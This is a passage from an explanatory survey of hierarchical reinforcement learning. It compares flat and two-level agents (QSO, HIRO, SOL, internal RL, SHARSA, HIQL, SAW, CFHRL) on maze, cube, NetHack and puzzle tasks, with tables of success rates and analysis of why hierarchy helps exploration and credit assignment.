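QSO balances these demands by training the code through value functions at both levels. The low-level value function depends on which motor command the agent chooses, so it separates the codes of targets that need different commands. The high-level one lets targets with similar consequences share a code. Removing the low-level signal reduced success on the two-cube task from 70% to 47%, and removing the high-level signal reduced success in the giant maze from 68% to 38%.

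The tests covered 11 of the hardest OGBench tasks and included two flat baselines. IQL chooses single actions, and QC chooses chunks of actions. ASO is a control that works like QSO but uses complete states as subgoals. Some of the success rates were:

| Task | IQL (flat) | QC (flat) | ASO (two-level) | QSO (two-level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze, four-legged robot | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
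| Giant maze, humanoid | 1% | 0% | 44% | 90% |
| Two cubes | 20% | 72% | 68% | 70% |
| Three cubes | 6% | 23% | 4% | 22% |
| Four cubes | 0% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Small button puzzle | 100% | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Average of all 11 | 29% | 32% | 47% | 54% |

In the humanoid maze, QSO's success rate is twice ASO's, which shows how much the choice of code can matter. In the maze with the four-legged robot, complete states work just as well, and both two-level methods are far ahead of the flat ones. Hierarchy shows no such advantage on the cube tasks. QSO and the flat chunking method score about the same with two cubes, and both get much worse as the number of cubes grows. HIQL, the two-level method from the earlier AntMaze comparison, averaged only 20% over the 11 tasks, less than either flat baseline.

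When a task involves several objects, a subgoal may require the robot to change too many of them at once. In *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026) represent each object separately. Their subgoals change about one object at a time, compared with about three for rival methods. On their hardest task, they report a 150% increase in success over the strongest rival. The method also works to some extent with twice as many objects as in training.

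Chance events are also a problem for QSO and other methods that label a recording with the outcome it happened to have. The shortcut described earlier leads to one of two exits at random. Every recording that ends at the left exit becomes an example of the option "go to the left exit", and in those recordings the shortcut always led there. The high level therefore learns that the robot can take the shortcut and still choose its exit, when the robot will end up at the other exit half the time.

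## When agents learn by trial and error, what does hierarchy add?

By 2019, two-level agents could solve simulated robot tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues ran experiments to find out why, using four tasks with the same four-legged robot. In AntMaze, the robot has to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor. In AntPush, it has to push a block to the right, out of its way, to reach the target. In AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, it has to push a small block to a target location.

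The study trained three two-level agents for 10 million steps each and averaged the results over five runs. The first used HIRO, which rewrites old subgoals to suit the current low-level policy. The second used HIRO with a low level that also learned from failed attempts by treating the states it reached as its goals. The third chose among five options. The flat agents used the same basic learning algorithm and made almost no progress, with or without n-step returns.

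The researchers considered four possible reasons for this gap. High-level actions last longer than motor commands, and they also mean more ("go two metres left" instead of a set of joint forces). Either property could make training easier or exploration better:

| | Actions last longer | Actions mean more |
|---|---|---|
| Easier training | Rewards pass back through fewer decisions | Future reward is easier to predict from a destination than from joint forces |
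| Better exploration | The robot keeps trying one thing for several steps | Random destinations take the robot to new places, while random joint movements mostly make it twitch |

A hierarchical agent normally gets all four at once, so its success doesn't show which of them matter.

### Separating training from exploration

HIRO's standard interval of ten steps sets both how long the robot keeps each subgoal while acting and how many steps each training example for the high level covers. Nachum and colleagues split these into two settings and varied one at a time.

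In AntMaze and AntPush, the agent did much worse when training examples covered only one step, but among multi-step examples, longer ones brought no consistent improvement. If the shorter horizon were the main benefit of hierarchy, we would expect longer examples to keep helping.

How long the robot kept each subgoal made no difference in AntMaze, but keeping subgoals longer tended to help in the other three tasks. Even an agent that chose a new subgoal at every step often made progress where flat agents had not, so neither setting could explain the whole gap.

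The next experiment trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. Both collected their own experience, but 30% of the shadow's training data came from the hierarchical agent. The shadow had to learn joint commands directly, without subgoals. If subgoals made the learning problem easier, the shadow should have fallen behind even with good data.

With 3-step returns, the shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical agent in three tasks and slightly worse in AntMaze. It needed both n-step returns and the hierarchical agent's experience, since flat agents that used them but learned only from their own experience had failed. Evidently a flat agent could learn these tasks once it had seen useful behaviour, but it rarely found such behaviour by itself.

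The researchers applied the discount factor only once per n-step return, as they did for the high level, so 3-step returns also tripled the shadow's effective horizon. This may explain some of the benefit they attribute to n-step returns.

### Exploring without a high level

If exploration was the main obstacle, a flat agent that explored better should succeed without help from a hierarchical one. Nachum and colleagues tested two ways to improve a flat agent's exploration.

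Explore & Exploit trains two flat policies. The first learns to earn the task's reward, and the second learns to reach positions that a random process picks. At regular intervals, the agent gives control to the first policy with 80% probability or the second with 20%. Both policies learn from all of the agent's experience, and neither sets goals for the other.

Switching Ensemble trains five policies on the task's reward and regularly switches to one of them at random. The policies behave differently, so the robot tries a variety of things, each for a while.

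Compared with the hierarchical agent, the flat agents performed as follows:

| Task | Shadow agent | Explore & Exploit | Switching Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Slightly worse | About the same | About the same |
| AntPush | About the same | About the same | Worse |
| AntBlock | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| AntBlockMaze | About the same | Worse | About the same |

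In each of the four tasks, at least one of the two exploration methods matched the hierarchical agent, but neither matched it in all four, and a researcher facing a new task wouldn't know in advance which to use. Both methods usually did better when they switched policies every few steps rather than at every step.

Explore & Exploit also keeps much of what makes a hierarchy work. It has a goal-reaching policy much like HIRO's low level, and it relies on the same prior knowledge that positions make good goals. Like HIRO, it benefits from keeping its two policies in separate networks, and both methods got worse when the researchers merged the policies into one network. It lacks a high-level policy that chooses the goals, but it did not need one in three of the four tasks.

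Nachum and colleagues acknowledge limits to this conclusion. They tested only a few designs, in which the high level always acts at fixed intervals. They did not test whether an agent can reuse its skills in new tasks, which may be one of the better reasons to have a hierarchy. Tasks with rarer rewards might also need other kinds of exploration. They also did not vary the length of any task, so their results can't show whether the advantage of hierarchy grows with the horizon.

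### How much does it help to keep going?

A simple calculation shows why it helps to stick with one behaviour, and also why this may not be enough for long tasks. Suppose a robot in a long corridor moves one step left or right at random each time. After N steps, its typical distance from the start is √N, or about 32 steps after 1,000 moves. Now suppose that it keeps each direction for c steps before choosing again. It then makes N/c random moves of length c, so its typical distance is

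c · √(N/c) = √(c·N)

With c = 10, that is 100 steps instead of 32. Equivalently, the robot needs about D²/c steps to reach a typical distance D from the start. For a distance of 1,000 steps, it needs about a million steps without persistence and 100,000 with it.

Exploration of this kind cuts the time to reach a target tenfold at every distance. With or without it, a target twice as far away takes four times as long to reach, so this exploration doesn't make the agent scale better unless c grows with the distance. The proofs about ready-made options had the same limitation.

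Real exploration is rarely a pure random walk, because the agent learns as it explores and can return to promising places. Even so, the calculation suggests that ten-step subgoals would do little to help the robot find a kitchen 1,000 steps away.

### Similar results in simpler worlds

Jong, Hester and Stone had reached a similar conclusion in 2008, using options in small grid worlds. According to Nachum and colleagues, the 2008 study found that exploration was a key benefit, but only with specially designed options and extensive prior knowledge about the task. Most of the other gains came from experience replay (storing past steps and training on them again), and a flat agent with experience replay did just as well.

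The effects of options and experience replay could easily be confused because both can carry value back from later states to earlier ones. An option can do this in a single update, from the state where it ends to the state where it began, while replay goes over the steps in between many times. Flat agents now commonly use experience replay, so beating a flat agent without it would be weak evidence for hierarchy today.

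A third study, *Does Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Outperform Standard Reinforcement Learning in Goal-Oriented Environments?* (2023), compared flat and hierarchical methods in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft with several levels of difficulty. Without prior knowledge, predefined subgoals and carefully shaped rewards, the hierarchical methods did not outperform all of the flat ones.

One possible explanation in the study is that the skills an agent discovers don't match the steps of the task. To make a tool, for example, a player might have to gather wood, find a workbench, and then combine the materials. An agent that builds skills from actions that often occur together may instead learn to walk to the edge of the map, a skill that doesn't correspond to any of those steps.

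But there is also evidence that hierarchy can make training easier even when it doesn't improve exploration. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (de Vries, Moerland and Plaat, 2022) compared hierarchical and flat learners on small problems, with any benefits from exploration, generalisation and transfer removed. The hierarchical learner still did better than comparable flat ones.

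Their explanation is that hierarchy lets value pass over detours. Suppose a robot takes ten steps to reach the mug, and the third is a random move that its current policy would not have chosen. Some flat n-step methods stop counting rewards at such a move, because what follows no longer reflects the policy being evaluated, so the reward doesn't reach the states before the detour. The hierarchical learner, like Hierarchical Actor-Critic, records the state it reached as its subgoal and ignores the actions in between, so value passes over the detour in one update.

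This convenience takes memory, because the high level keeps an estimate for each combination of current state, subgoal and final goal. In the 450-state building from earlier, that could mean 450³, or about 91 million, estimates. A flat learner with four actions that also had to handle every goal would need 810,000.

The result doesn't necessarily contradict the shadow experiment. The flat agents there used n-step returns that don't stop at detours, and short returns were enough. How much hierarchy helps with training probably depends on which flat method it replaces, as it did in the AntMaze comparison with two flat methods.

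### A flat agent that learned a very long game

All of these experiments were small by the standards of modern machine learning, and a method that explores poorly may still succeed with enough practice. The best-known example of this kind of success is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI developed in 2018 and 2019 to play the video game Dota 2.

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made roughly 20,000 decisions per game for each character. A recurrent neural network chose each character's actions directly, with no high-level policy above it.

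On its page about OpenAI Five, OpenAI wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally believed long horizons "would require fundamentally new advances, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning". The results suggested to OpenAI that "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit", at least when they run at sufficient scale and have a reasonable way of exploring. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 180 years of games against itself every day. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games.

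The agent did not have to look ahead over the whole game, though. During training, OpenAI raised the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the effective horizon from 500 decisions (about one minute of game time) to about 3,300 (just over seven minutes). The agent also received rewards throughout the game for actions such as collecting gold and killing opponents, so it didn't have to work out which of 20,000 decisions had led to a win.

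OpenAI also helped by randomizing the starting conditions, which made the agent explore situations it would otherwise have missed. OpenAI used hand-written scripts to choose which items the characters bought, a part of the game that takes some long-term planning.

OpenAI Five shows that a flat policy can master a very long task when rewards are frequent and practice is almost unlimited. OpenAI published no comparison with a hierarchical agent, so the result doesn't show that hierarchy would have been useless. A hierarchical agent might have learned faster, or it might have run too slowly to get enough practice.

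### Hierarchy with 30 billion steps of practice

Speed was a serious obstacle. Graphics processors are fast because they run the same calculation for many games at once. A hierarchical agent may be making a high-level decision in one game while it is partway through an option with a different reward in another, so many earlier programs ran one game at a time.

Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, found a way around this. Their method, SOL, uses a single neural network for the high-level policy and all the options, with an extra input that identifies which of them is active. The extra parts make the network only 3% larger. They measured the speed of several methods on NetHack, a game in which the player descends through randomly generated dungeons and a successful game often lasts 10,000 to 100,000 steps. At the measured speeds,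 30 billion steps would take:

| Method | Steps per second | Time for 30 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| HIRO (two-level) | 55 | 17 years |
| Option-critic (two-level) | 75 | 13 years |
| Hierarchical RLlib (two-level) | 780 | 15 months |
| Multiple option-critic (two-level) | 1,200 | 10 months |
| SOL (two-level) | 43,000 | 8 days |
| APPO (flat) | 50,000 | 7 days |

SOL is about 35 times as fast as the fastest earlier hierarchical method and 86% as fast as the flat method. Each full training run on NetHack took about two weeks on a single graphics processor.

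SOL learns its options' policies, but for the NetHack experiments the researchers specified what each option should achieve. One option earned a reward when the game score rose, and the other when the character's health rose. The high-level policy's reward was the game score. Each time it chose an option, it also chose how long to run it from a list of doubling lengths (2, 4, 8 and so on).

Earlier methods that learned options tended to end up with single-step options, but SOL did not. In SOL, the high level gets about as much reward for running an option once for 16 steps as for running it twice for eight, and a bonus for varied choices keeps it from always picking the shortest length. SOL also limits the problems caused by learning both levels at once. When an option stops, the agent estimates the option's remaining value as if it had continued, so the estimate doesn't depend on what the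 high level chooses next.

Henaff and colleagues compared SOL with three agents that ran at similar speed. Two were flat. One of these learned from the score alone, and the other learned from a weighted sum of score and health, with weights the researchers tuned. The third agent had two levels but no option rewards. After 30 billion steps, these three had reached about the same score, while SOL's was clearly higher and still rising. The pattern was the same for two other characters with different starting abilities.

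They also combined SOL with Motif, which uses a language model to create additional rewards and previously had the best results on this task. The combination scored significantly higher than Motif did with a flat agent.

So neither the second level nor the extra rewards helped on its own. A flat agent that always gets a reward for health has a reason to avoid fights, even when fighting would help it. A hierarchical agent can choose to pursue health only when it needs to. SOL's high level chose the health option 96% of the time while the character was a beginner. The character still defended itself against attacking monsters, which made it stronger. Later, the high level chose the score option more often, and the character fought more and went deeper into the dungeon.

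### Was the long horizon really the problem?

Two smaller games, built with NetHack's software, show more clearly where SOL's advantage comes from. In TreasureDash, the player has 40 steps. Each piece of gold is worth 1 point, and leaving by the stairs is worth 20 but ends the game. The best plan is to walk right for 16 steps, collecting eight pieces of gold, and then walk left for 24 steps to the stairs, for a total of 28. SOL came close to 28. The other methods scored between 20 and 23, and more training did not raise their scores.

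Forty steps is not a very long horizon. The flat agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 40 steps away keeps 67% of its value. They probably struggled because small changes to a mediocre plan make it worse. An agent that collects gold until time runs out gets 20 points. If it turns back a little earlier, it collects less gold and scores lower, unless it leaves enough time to reach the stairs.

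SOL's results in mazes support the same conclusion. With enough training, flat agents solved every standard maze that Henaff and colleagues tested, so the researchers designed a harder one shaped like the letter G. The goal is close to the start but behind a wall. The agent earns a reward for getting closer to the goal, so it has to accept losses while it moves away before it can make progress. SOL succeeded about 70% of the time, and the other agents never did. SOL had an option for moving in each of the four directions, which makes it much easier to walk away from the goal for a while.

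In the other small game, ZombieHorde, the player has to retreat to a temple whenever its health gets low, because there are too many zombies to fight at once. The other agents stopped improving at about five kills, while SOL did significantly better. Delay matters more in this game because a full recovery can take over 100 steps without any reward, and at a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps only 37% of its value.

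The comparison may be unfair to the flat agents, because the high level in SOL's published code discounts once per decision. Its effective horizon is 100 decisions, or 3,200 steps if its options last 32 steps, compared with 100 steps for the flat agents. The researchers tuned the weights of the flat agents' rewards, but they list no discount factor other than 0.99. A higher value for the flat agents might have reduced SOL's lead in ZombieHorde and NetHack, though probably not in TreasureDash. The two-level agent without option rewards also did poorly, so a longer effective horizon can't fully explain SOL's lead.

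Exploration may account for much of the benefit of hierarchy in Henaff and colleagues' games, although they describe the games as tests of credit assignment. An agent that sometimes runs a health option for 64 steps will learn that resting helps, but an agent that chooses every step separately may never rest long enough to find out. Training a flat shadow agent on SOL's experience would help to settle this, but the researchers did not try it.

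SOL also depends on good option rewards. The researchers wrote them by hand, which took only a few lines of code because the games already track health and gold. They also tested a version that creates its own rewards, in which a classifier guesses from the state which option is running and options earn a reward for being recognisable. This version learned more slowly, but in both small games it reached about the same final score as SOL with hand-written rewards. Adding useless options also slowed SOL's learning without lowering its final score. So with enough practice, an agent can sort good options from bad ones, at least in small games. However, SOL needs a great deal of practice, and the researchers recommend it only where experience is easy to collect, as in video games and simulators.

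### Exploring inside a sequence model

Many of today's agents are sequence models, such as language models, which produce one token (a word or part of a word) or action at a time. During reinforcement learning, they explore by varying these small choices. If a reward comes only after a long series of correct choices, they may never find it.

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, proposed letting the agent explore inside the model instead. They call this internal RL and tested it in two simulated worlds. In one, an agent moves around a small grid with coloured squares and walls. In the other, a four-legged robot walks between coloured areas. Each task is to visit certain colours in a given order.

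The researchers first trained a sequence model to predict experts' actions on such tasks. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the experts' goals, but to predict the next action well, the model has to infer where the expert is heading. They found that a simple classifier could read the current subgoal from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

These activations can also be used to steer the model. Each layer passes a list of numbers, e, to the next. Halfway through the model, the researchers added a small change:

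e ← e + U·e

where U is a matrix. With the right U, the model kept choosing actions that led to a particular subgoal until it arrived. In effect, each matrix turns the sequence model into an option.

A second network, the metacontroller, learns to find these matrices without being given the subgoals. It produces a proposal z′ for a short code z that determines U, along with a switch β between 0 and 1. At each step,

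new z = β·z′ + (1 − β)·old z

When β is 0, the model keeps the old code, and when β is 1, it switches to the new one. During this stage, the metacontroller receives the entire recording, including the future. Its training rewards accurate predictions of the expert's actions and penalises codes that carry more information than necessary. Although it received no labels for when the subgoals changed, β stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert started a new subgoal.

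For reinforcement learning, the researchers froze the sequence model and the learned switch. A new high-level policy, using only past information, chose a code and kept it until the switch signaled a change. The sequence model acted as the low-level policy.

### One success in a million attempts

The final test on the grid was to visit 12 colours in order, with a single reward at the end. The recordings contained sequences of only six. When the sequence model simply generated actions, it succeeded about once in a million attempts. GRPO, a common method for fine-tuning language models, compares several attempts and reinforces the better ones, so it learns nothing when every attempt fails. It made no progress in either world in a million episodes, while internal RL reached a high success rate in both.

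The structure of the task explains much of this difference. The colours come in four fixed pairs, so visiting 12 colours means completing six subgoals. If an agent could carry out each subgoal perfectly and chose among the four at random, it would succeed once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. That is about 250 times more often than once in a million, and often enough for learning to begin.

The test was also especially hard for a model that imitates its training data, because the final task consists entirely of transitions that never appear in the recordings. In them, the first pair is never followed directly by the second, the second by the third, the third by the fourth, or the fourth by the first. The metacontroller's training encourages each code to be independent of the previous one, which makes it much easier for the agent to try new combinations.

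A control experiment in which the metacontroller had to choose a new code at every step suggests that exploration was only part of the benefit. This agent also started with a high success rate, so it explored well enough to find rewards, but it failed to improve. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, because it is much easier to work out which decisions led to the reward when there are only a handful per episode instead of one at every step. This is better evidence than the four ant tasks provided that hierarchy makes training easier, perhaps because the reward here came only once, at the end.

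Two other controls also failed. One was an earlier hierarchical method that also learns from unlabelled recordings. In the other, the researchers trained the sequence model and the metacontroller together instead of freezing the model first. The metacontroller then usually switched only once, at the beginning, which left the agent with one option for the whole task.

Kobayashi and colleagues built every task as a chain of reusable subgoals, and every recording shows an expert working through such a chain, so there was a clean hierarchy to discover. They urge caution about the size of the advantage because their experiments were so controlled. They suggest trying the method on reasoning in language models, but a proof or program may not divide into a few pieces that the model has already seen many times.

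## Does hierarchy help agents that learn from recorded data?

An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings doesn't explore, so better exploration can't explain any advantage hierarchy gives it. Yet in the earlier AntMaze comparison, the two-level method HIQL far outperformed a flat method with the same type of value function. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that HIQL trains its value function with ordinary one-step targets. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on multi-step rewards either, so the second level must be helping in some other way.

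### Four hard tasks and a billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues tested whether ordinary offline methods can solve long tasks if they get enough data. They chose four tasks. In one, a robot arm has to move eight cubes to given positions. Two others are versions of the puzzle Lights Out, with 20 and 24 buttons, in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a simulated humanoid has to walk through a giant maze.

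Scripts produced the recordings by placing a random cube somewhere, pressing buttons in random order, or walking to random points. The datasets ranged from a million steps to a billion, and the largest were about 1,000 times the usual size. For the robot arm, a billion steps contain about 10 million movements of roughly 100 steps each.

The researchers removed other difficulties where they could. They gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and left out goals that were too unlike the recorded ones. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons when trained on recordings from the same scripts, so the recordings probably weren't the problem.

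The first experiments tested four flat methods. One only imitates the recorded actions. IQL and SAC+BC learn a value function by TD learning and then a policy that seeks high values while staying close to the recorded actions. CRL learns its values without TD learning. None of the four solved all the tasks, and none ever succeeded with eight cubes. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC succeeded 17% of the time with a million steps of recorded data and 16% with a billion.

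Even these averages overstate performance. Each task has five goals, and on the 20-button puzzle with a billion steps, IQL reached one goal 97% of the time and never reached the other four.

Larger networks did not solve the problem. The largest, with 591 million parameters, took eight days to train. It improved some results to a degree, but performance often levelled off or fell as networks grew. Larger batches, longer training and a penalty on large weights all helped in the humanoid maze, but not on the other three tasks. The maze results therefore had several causes, while the long horizon is a more convincing explanation for the cube and puzzle results. But a task with eight cubes also has far more possible arrangements than one with two, so comparing them isolates the effect of length less cleanly than the combination lock did.

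### The value horizon and the policy horizon

Park and colleagues distinguish two ways a distant goal makes learning hard. The value horizon is the number of successive updates needed to carry information about the goal back to the current state. The policy horizon concerns the policy itself, since even with a perfect value function, a flat policy has to learn the right motor command for every combination of state and distant goal. For a robot in a maze, that command may depend on the layout of the entire maze. A low-level policy with a subgoal two metres away has much less to learn.

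A method can shorten either horizon without shortening the other. For example, the n-step version of SAC+BC shortens the value horizon but keeps a flat policy. Its n is 50 for the cubes and the maze and 25 for the puzzles.

Hierarchical behaviour cloning shortens the policy horizon and learns only by imitation, without a value function. Its high level learns to predict the state n steps ahead, given the final goal, and its low level learns to predict the action that leads to that state.

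HIQL also shortens the policy horizon alone. It learns one value function with one-step targets and uses it to train both levels. The high level imitates recorded moves to a state w several steps ahead, and gives each move the weight

exp(α · [V(w, G) − V(s, G)])

where s is the current state, G is the final goal and α sets how selective the agent is. Moves that bring the robot closer to the goal therefore count for more. The low level imitates single actions in the same way, but judges them by their progress towards w.

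To see why this helps, suppose the robot gets −1 per step, the discount factor is 0.999 and the goal is 1,000 steps away. The true value is about −632, and one good step raises it by only 0.37. If the estimates are off by 1%, or about 6, the agent can't tell a good step from a bad one. For a subgoal 25 steps away, the value is about −25 and a good step raises it by 0.98, while a 1% error is only 0.25. The high level still has to judge the distant goal, but it compares moves of 25 steps, which raise the value by about 9, more than the error of 6.

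SHARSA, which Park and colleagues introduced, shortens both horizons. It learns from segments of n steps, where s is now the first state of a segment and w the last:

1. The high-level policy learns to predict w from s and the goal G.
2. The low-level policy learns to predict the segment's first action from s and w.
3. An estimate Q(s, w, G), the value of choosing w as a subgoal, learns towards the discounted sum of the n rewards plus gⁿ · V(w, G), where g is the discount factor.
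4. V(s, G) learns towards Q(s, w, G), averaged over the subgoals in the recordings.

At every step, the agent samples 32 possible subgoals from the high-level policy, keeps the one with the highest Q-value, and gets an action from the low-level policy. It therefore never commits to a subgoal for the full 25 or 50 steps.

The value estimates describe the random behaviour in the recordings, and all of the improvement comes from picking the best of 32 sampled subgoals. A common alternative, gradually adjusting a subgoal in the direction that raises its value, makes little sense when part of the subgoal is whether a button is on or off. It worked worse in the tests, especially on the puzzles. A variant called double SHARSA also draws 32 actions at the low level and picks the best using a second value function.

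### Which tasks needed a second level?

The success rates below are for a billion recorded steps, except those for the maze, which are for 100 million:

| Method | Horizon it shortens | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (flat) | Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| SAC+BC (flat) | Neither | 0% | 16% | 16% | 36% |
| n-step SAC+BC (flat) | Value | 0% | 71% | 36% | 91% |
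| Hierarchical behaviour cloning | Policy | 27% | 5% | 4% | 27% |
| HIQL (two-level) | Policy | 22% | 10% | 10% | 76% |
| SHARSA (two-level) | Both | 21% | 96% | 71% | 53% |
| Double SHARSA (two-level) | Both | 16% | 98% | 72% | 68% |

Two comparisons are especially informative because each changes little besides one component. Adding n-step returns to SAC+BC, without any hierarchy, raised success by 55 points in both the maze and the 20-button puzzle. In the maze, this beat every two-level method. Adding a second level to behaviour cloning made little difference on the puzzles but raised success with eight cubes from zero to 27%.

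Only agents with a hierarchical policy succeeded with eight cubes, probably because the final goal specifies eight positions but not which cube to move next. A state 50 steps ahead usually differs from the current one in the position of one cube, so it is a much clearer target for the low-level policy.

SHARSA's success on the cube task, though, came almost entirely from one of the five goals, which it reached 99% of the time. It reached another goal 6% of the time and the rest almost never. It had averaged 36% with 100 million steps of data and did worse with a billion. Hierarchical behaviour cloning, which doesn't learn from rewards, scored slightly higher than SHARSA at a billion steps. On this task, the benefit therefore came from imitating in two stages, and learned values added little or nothing.

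The puzzles are the strongest evidence for shortening both horizons. But besides having a second level, SHARSA uses a more flexible type of policy than n-step SAC+BC, learns its values differently and chooses among samples. The experiments did not include a flat agent with all of the other three features, so they don't show how much of SHARSA's 25-point lead on the 20-button puzzle comes from hierarchy.

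The ranking also depends on the amount of data. With a million steps of data from the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC succeeded 17% of the time, while its n-step version and all the two-level methods were at or near zero. With ten million steps, SHARSA reached 95% and n-step SAC+BC reached 40%. This reversal may be partly due to tuning, since the researchers tuned every method on the billion-step datasets.

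Park and colleagues list several limits of their work. No method mastered all four tasks. Using two levels reduces the accumulation of errors in TD learning but doesn't eliminate it, and they call for a simple way to add more levels. SHARSA also relies on the recorded behaviour being nearly optimal over short segments. The scripts that produced the recordings made this likely, because they carried out one simple movement after another and used an expert low-level controller in the maze. Recordings of people or of less orderly robots may be less suitable. Shortening the horizon can also discard information the agent needs, as in the two-key example.

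### Hierarchy in training, a flat policy in action

Zhou and Kao tried to find out what makes HIQL work so that they could give a flat policy the same benefit. They first tested whether HIQL's advantage comes from less noisy values. They trained a flat policy for the distant goal, but judged its actions by their progress towards a nearby subgoal that a high-level policy had proposed. In the large AntMaze, this raised success from 16% to 55%. A comparable version of HIQL reached 90%, so clearer values seem to account for only about half of HIQL's lead over the original flat policy.

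They attributed the rest to the examples the low level learns from. HIQL trains its low level on states that the recorded robot reached a few steps later. The recorded action is usually a good way to reach such a state. It is much less likely to be a good way to reach a distant goal, or a subgoal the agent made up, because few recordings contain the best route between two distant places.

At every step, HIQL uses the action its low-level policy chooses for a nearby subgoal as a stand-in for the best action for the distant goal. Zhou and Kao call this policy bootstrapping, by analogy with TD learning, which updates one value estimate using another. HIQL bootstraps while acting, whereas their method, SAW, does so during training.

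SAW first learns a value function, then a subpolicy that reaches nearby states. Finally, it trains a flat policy π to maximise

exp(α · A(a)) · log π(a | s, G) − exp(β · A(w)) · KL(π(· | s, G) ‖ π_sub(· | s, w))

The first term rewards the flat policy for imitating the recorded action a, with more weight if the action gains value with respect to the goal. The second term uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It penalises the flat policy for choosing actions differently from the subpolicy π_sub when the subpolicy is heading for w. Here w is a state that came a little later in the same recording, and

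A(w) = V(w, G) − V(s, G)

is the progress that reaching w would make towards the goal.

Suppose the robot is in the corridor and its goal is the kitchen. In one recording, a robot went from there to the double doors, and in another it turned back to the lobby. If the doors have a value 2 higher than the robot's current position and the lobby has a value 2 lower, then with β = 1 the weights are 7.4 and 0.14. The flat policy therefore learns to act in the corridor as the subpolicy would to reach the doors. For distant goals, single actions barely differ in value, so the first term gives little guidance and the second matters more.

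After training, the agent discards the subpolicy and acts with the flat policy alone. It never generates a subgoal, because all the subgoals in training came from the recordings. An earlier method, RIS, also trained a flat policy from a subgoal-reaching one, but it used a model to generate the subgoals. An offline version of RIS did much worse in Zhou and Kao's tests.

They compared SAW with HIQL and five flat methods on 20 datasets from OGBench. In the mazes, the success rates of the two leading methods were:

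| Robot and method | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, HIQL (two-level) | 79% | 58% | 46% |
| Point, SAW (flat) | 97% | 85% | 68% |
| Four-legged, HIQL (two-level) | 96% | 91% | 65% |
| Four-legged, SAW (flat) | 97% | 90% | 73% |
| Humanoid, HIQL (two-level) | 89% | 49% | 12% |
| Humanoid, SAW (flat) | 88% | 46% | 35% |

For the two walking robots, the flat policy and the hierarchical one that inspired it perform about equally in the medium and large mazes. The flat policy does better in the giant maze, where the humanoid may need up to 3,000 steps. So in these mazes, the flat policy handles longer tasks at least as well as the hierarchical one.

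Zhou and Kao attribute HIQL's weakness in the giant mazes to the subgoals it has to generate. Its high level can't predict a complete body position and location well enough, so it predicts a compressed description instead. In the giant mazes, that description leaves out too much information for the low level to act well. When SAW's subpolicy used the same compressed descriptions, its performance also dropped.

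When the four-legged robot received only camera images, SAW's success in the giant maze fell to 10%, compared with 47% for CRL, because training of the value function broke down. With three cubes, no method exceeded 4% success with exact positions or 21% with camera images. Zhou and Kao did not test eight cubes or datasets of 100 million steps, so their results don't show whether a flat policy trained this way could solve the task that every flat method failed in Park and colleagues' study.

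SAW acts with a flat policy, but its training still relies on a subpolicy for short distances and on subgoals that are scored for progress using the value function. This is evidence that hierarchy makes learning easier but that the agent does not need it once it has learned. The shadow agents in Nachum and colleagues' experiments also support this, since a flat policy could learn from a hierarchical agent's experience what it could not discover on its own.

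### Do more levels help?

If one subgoal makes a distant goal easier to reach, a second subgoal on the way to the first might make it easier still. Ke, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* with CFHRL, which adds a refinement planner above a two-level agent like HIQL.

The planner starts with the final goal and uses the value function to estimate how hard it is to reach. If the goal is close enough, the planner passes it to the levels below. Otherwise it proposes states in between until one is close enough to be the target. The agent moves towards this target for a short time and then plans again from the final goal.

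To train the planner, CFHRL draws 16 candidate states from the recordings for each example and scores each by the harder of the two journeys it creates:

max(D(s, u), D(u, G))

D estimates how difficult it is to get from one state to another, and u is the candidate state. If the goal is 80 steps away, a candidate halfway there scores 40, while one five steps from the start scores 75. The planner learns to propose states with low scores.

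Ke and colleagues give an argument for starting with large divisions. Suppose a high level always chooses between a subgoal k steps towards the goal and one k steps away from it, and its estimates of the remaining distance are less accurate for distant goals. The two subgoals' distances from the goal differ by 2k steps however far away the goal is, so as the goal gets farther away, the errors outgrow this difference and the choice approaches chance. With k = 25 and typical errors of 10% of the distance, the agent picks the wrong direction 0.03% of the time when the goal is 100 steps away, 36% of the time at 1,000 steps and 49% at 10,000.

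Choosing a state roughly halfway tolerates larger errors, because a good candidate and a bad one may differ by hundreds of steps. It also takes few decisions, since six successful halvings reduce 1,000 steps to under 25. The argument assumes that the errors for the two subgoals are independent. A neural network's errors for nearby states are probably similar and partly cancel, so real agents should go off course less often than these figures suggest.

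In the main test of the idea, the researchers kept the value learning the same and varied only the levels above it. AntSoccer, the third task below, requires a four-legged robot to move a ball:

| Agent | Point, giant maze | Humanoid, giant maze | AntSoccer, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Two levels, no refinement planner | 46% | 12% | 13% |
| One forced refinement | 69% | 9% | 16% |
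| Two forced refinements | 37% | 2% | 0% |
| Three forced refinements | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Refinement until the target is close enough | 82% | 42% | 16% |

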